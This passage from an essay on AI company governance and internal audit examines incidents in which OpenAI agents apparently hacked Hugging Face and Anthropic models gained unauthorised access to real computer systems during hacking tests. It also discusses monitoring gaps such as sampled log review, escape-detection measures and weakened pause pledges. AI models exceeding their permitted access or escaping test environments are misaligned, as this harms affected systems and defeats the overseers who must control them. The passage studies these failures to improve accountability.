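OpenAI also invited in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. But it doesn't verify the corrections, because OpenAI's planned remedies and internal investigation were outside its scope, as were earlier incidents from the models' training. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm the claims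 in it.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says it was allowed to examine 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. On either account, the researchers did little to examine why the warnings in May, June and early July didn't lead anyone to stop the tests, which is the most important question for governance.

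The three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice in response to their questions and the gaps they pointed out in the data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

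METR's staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Internal auditors wouldn't need an invitation, but they would face a different pressure because they would be criticising their own employer.

Internal auditors at OpenAI could now test the corrections. They could trigger a realistic alert without warning, time the response and see whether anyone paused the activity. They could also run the July records through the new monitoring to check the claim that it would have given more than a day's notice.

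### Anthropic looks at its own tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office. The office also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

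That may be too harsh, since Anthropic did find them once it looked, though it acknowledges that a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. An outside firm's environment was still connected to the internet by mistake, although the model was told in its instructions that it had no connection.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. A sample can easily miss a few rare events. For example, if three of 30,000 tests had gone wrong and Anthropic had reviewed a random 5% of the records, it would have had about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of seeing at least one of the three.

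An audit could instead have tested the configuration by asking each outside firm to show, before a round of tests began, that the environment had no connection to the internet. This check requires some technical skill but no judgment about how models reason. It also requires auditors to include outside firms in the audit universe. Anthropic says that its security work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all".

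Anthropic has since built a system meant to detect when a model tries to escape, block the attempt, end the test and alert a person. It has also asked outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to practices that include checking the configuration before every evaluation. It resumed its internal and external hacking tests with these measures in place. On 31 August, it said it was planning an independent review with METR, so at that point the company was vouching for its own corrections.

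In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its "pre-release auditing" had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. The phrase refers to tests of the model's behaviour, not to internal audit. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a deliberately misconfigured task that a model can't solve within the rules.

Neither OpenAI's report nor Anthropic's August post credits internal audit with finding any of these problems. Security tools, engineers, another company's announcement and a competitor's disclosure revealed them. This doesn't prove that either company lacks internal auditors, or that internal auditors would have done better.

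METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of incidents in which models misbehave, and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Internal auditors could also compare the log with security alerts to check whether it was complete, then check whether managers had fixed what they promised to fix.

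### Promises that companies withdrew or weakened

A company that openly withdraws a promise hasn't broken it. An auditor should check whether the company disclosed the change, followed its own procedure and gave its real reasons.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic published the new policy and defended it, so the change was disclosed. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher reports another reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because acknowledging such capabilities could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic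 made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

An auditor could test parts of Anthropic's explanation, though not whether the company was right about its competitors. The auditor could reread earlier decisions about what the models were capable of and check whether borderline judgements had consistently gone in the company's favour. The auditor could also check whether any model was about to trigger a pause when the policy changed. If one was, the board should have known that before it approved the change. The minutes would show whether the board knew, and whether it had consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the policy requires.

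Gallagher describes Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 as much thinner than its voluntary policy and without binding safeguards. She expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed this inadequate framework, because she thinks Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. She proposes that an independent body write the standards, as happens in accounting. She also cites Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

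The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its expert reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that these statements apply only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, agree to stop at the same time on terms others can verify. None of the companies has committed to going first or defined what would trigger a pause. An auditor would have almost nothing to test, because a company can't break such a promise until that agreement exists.
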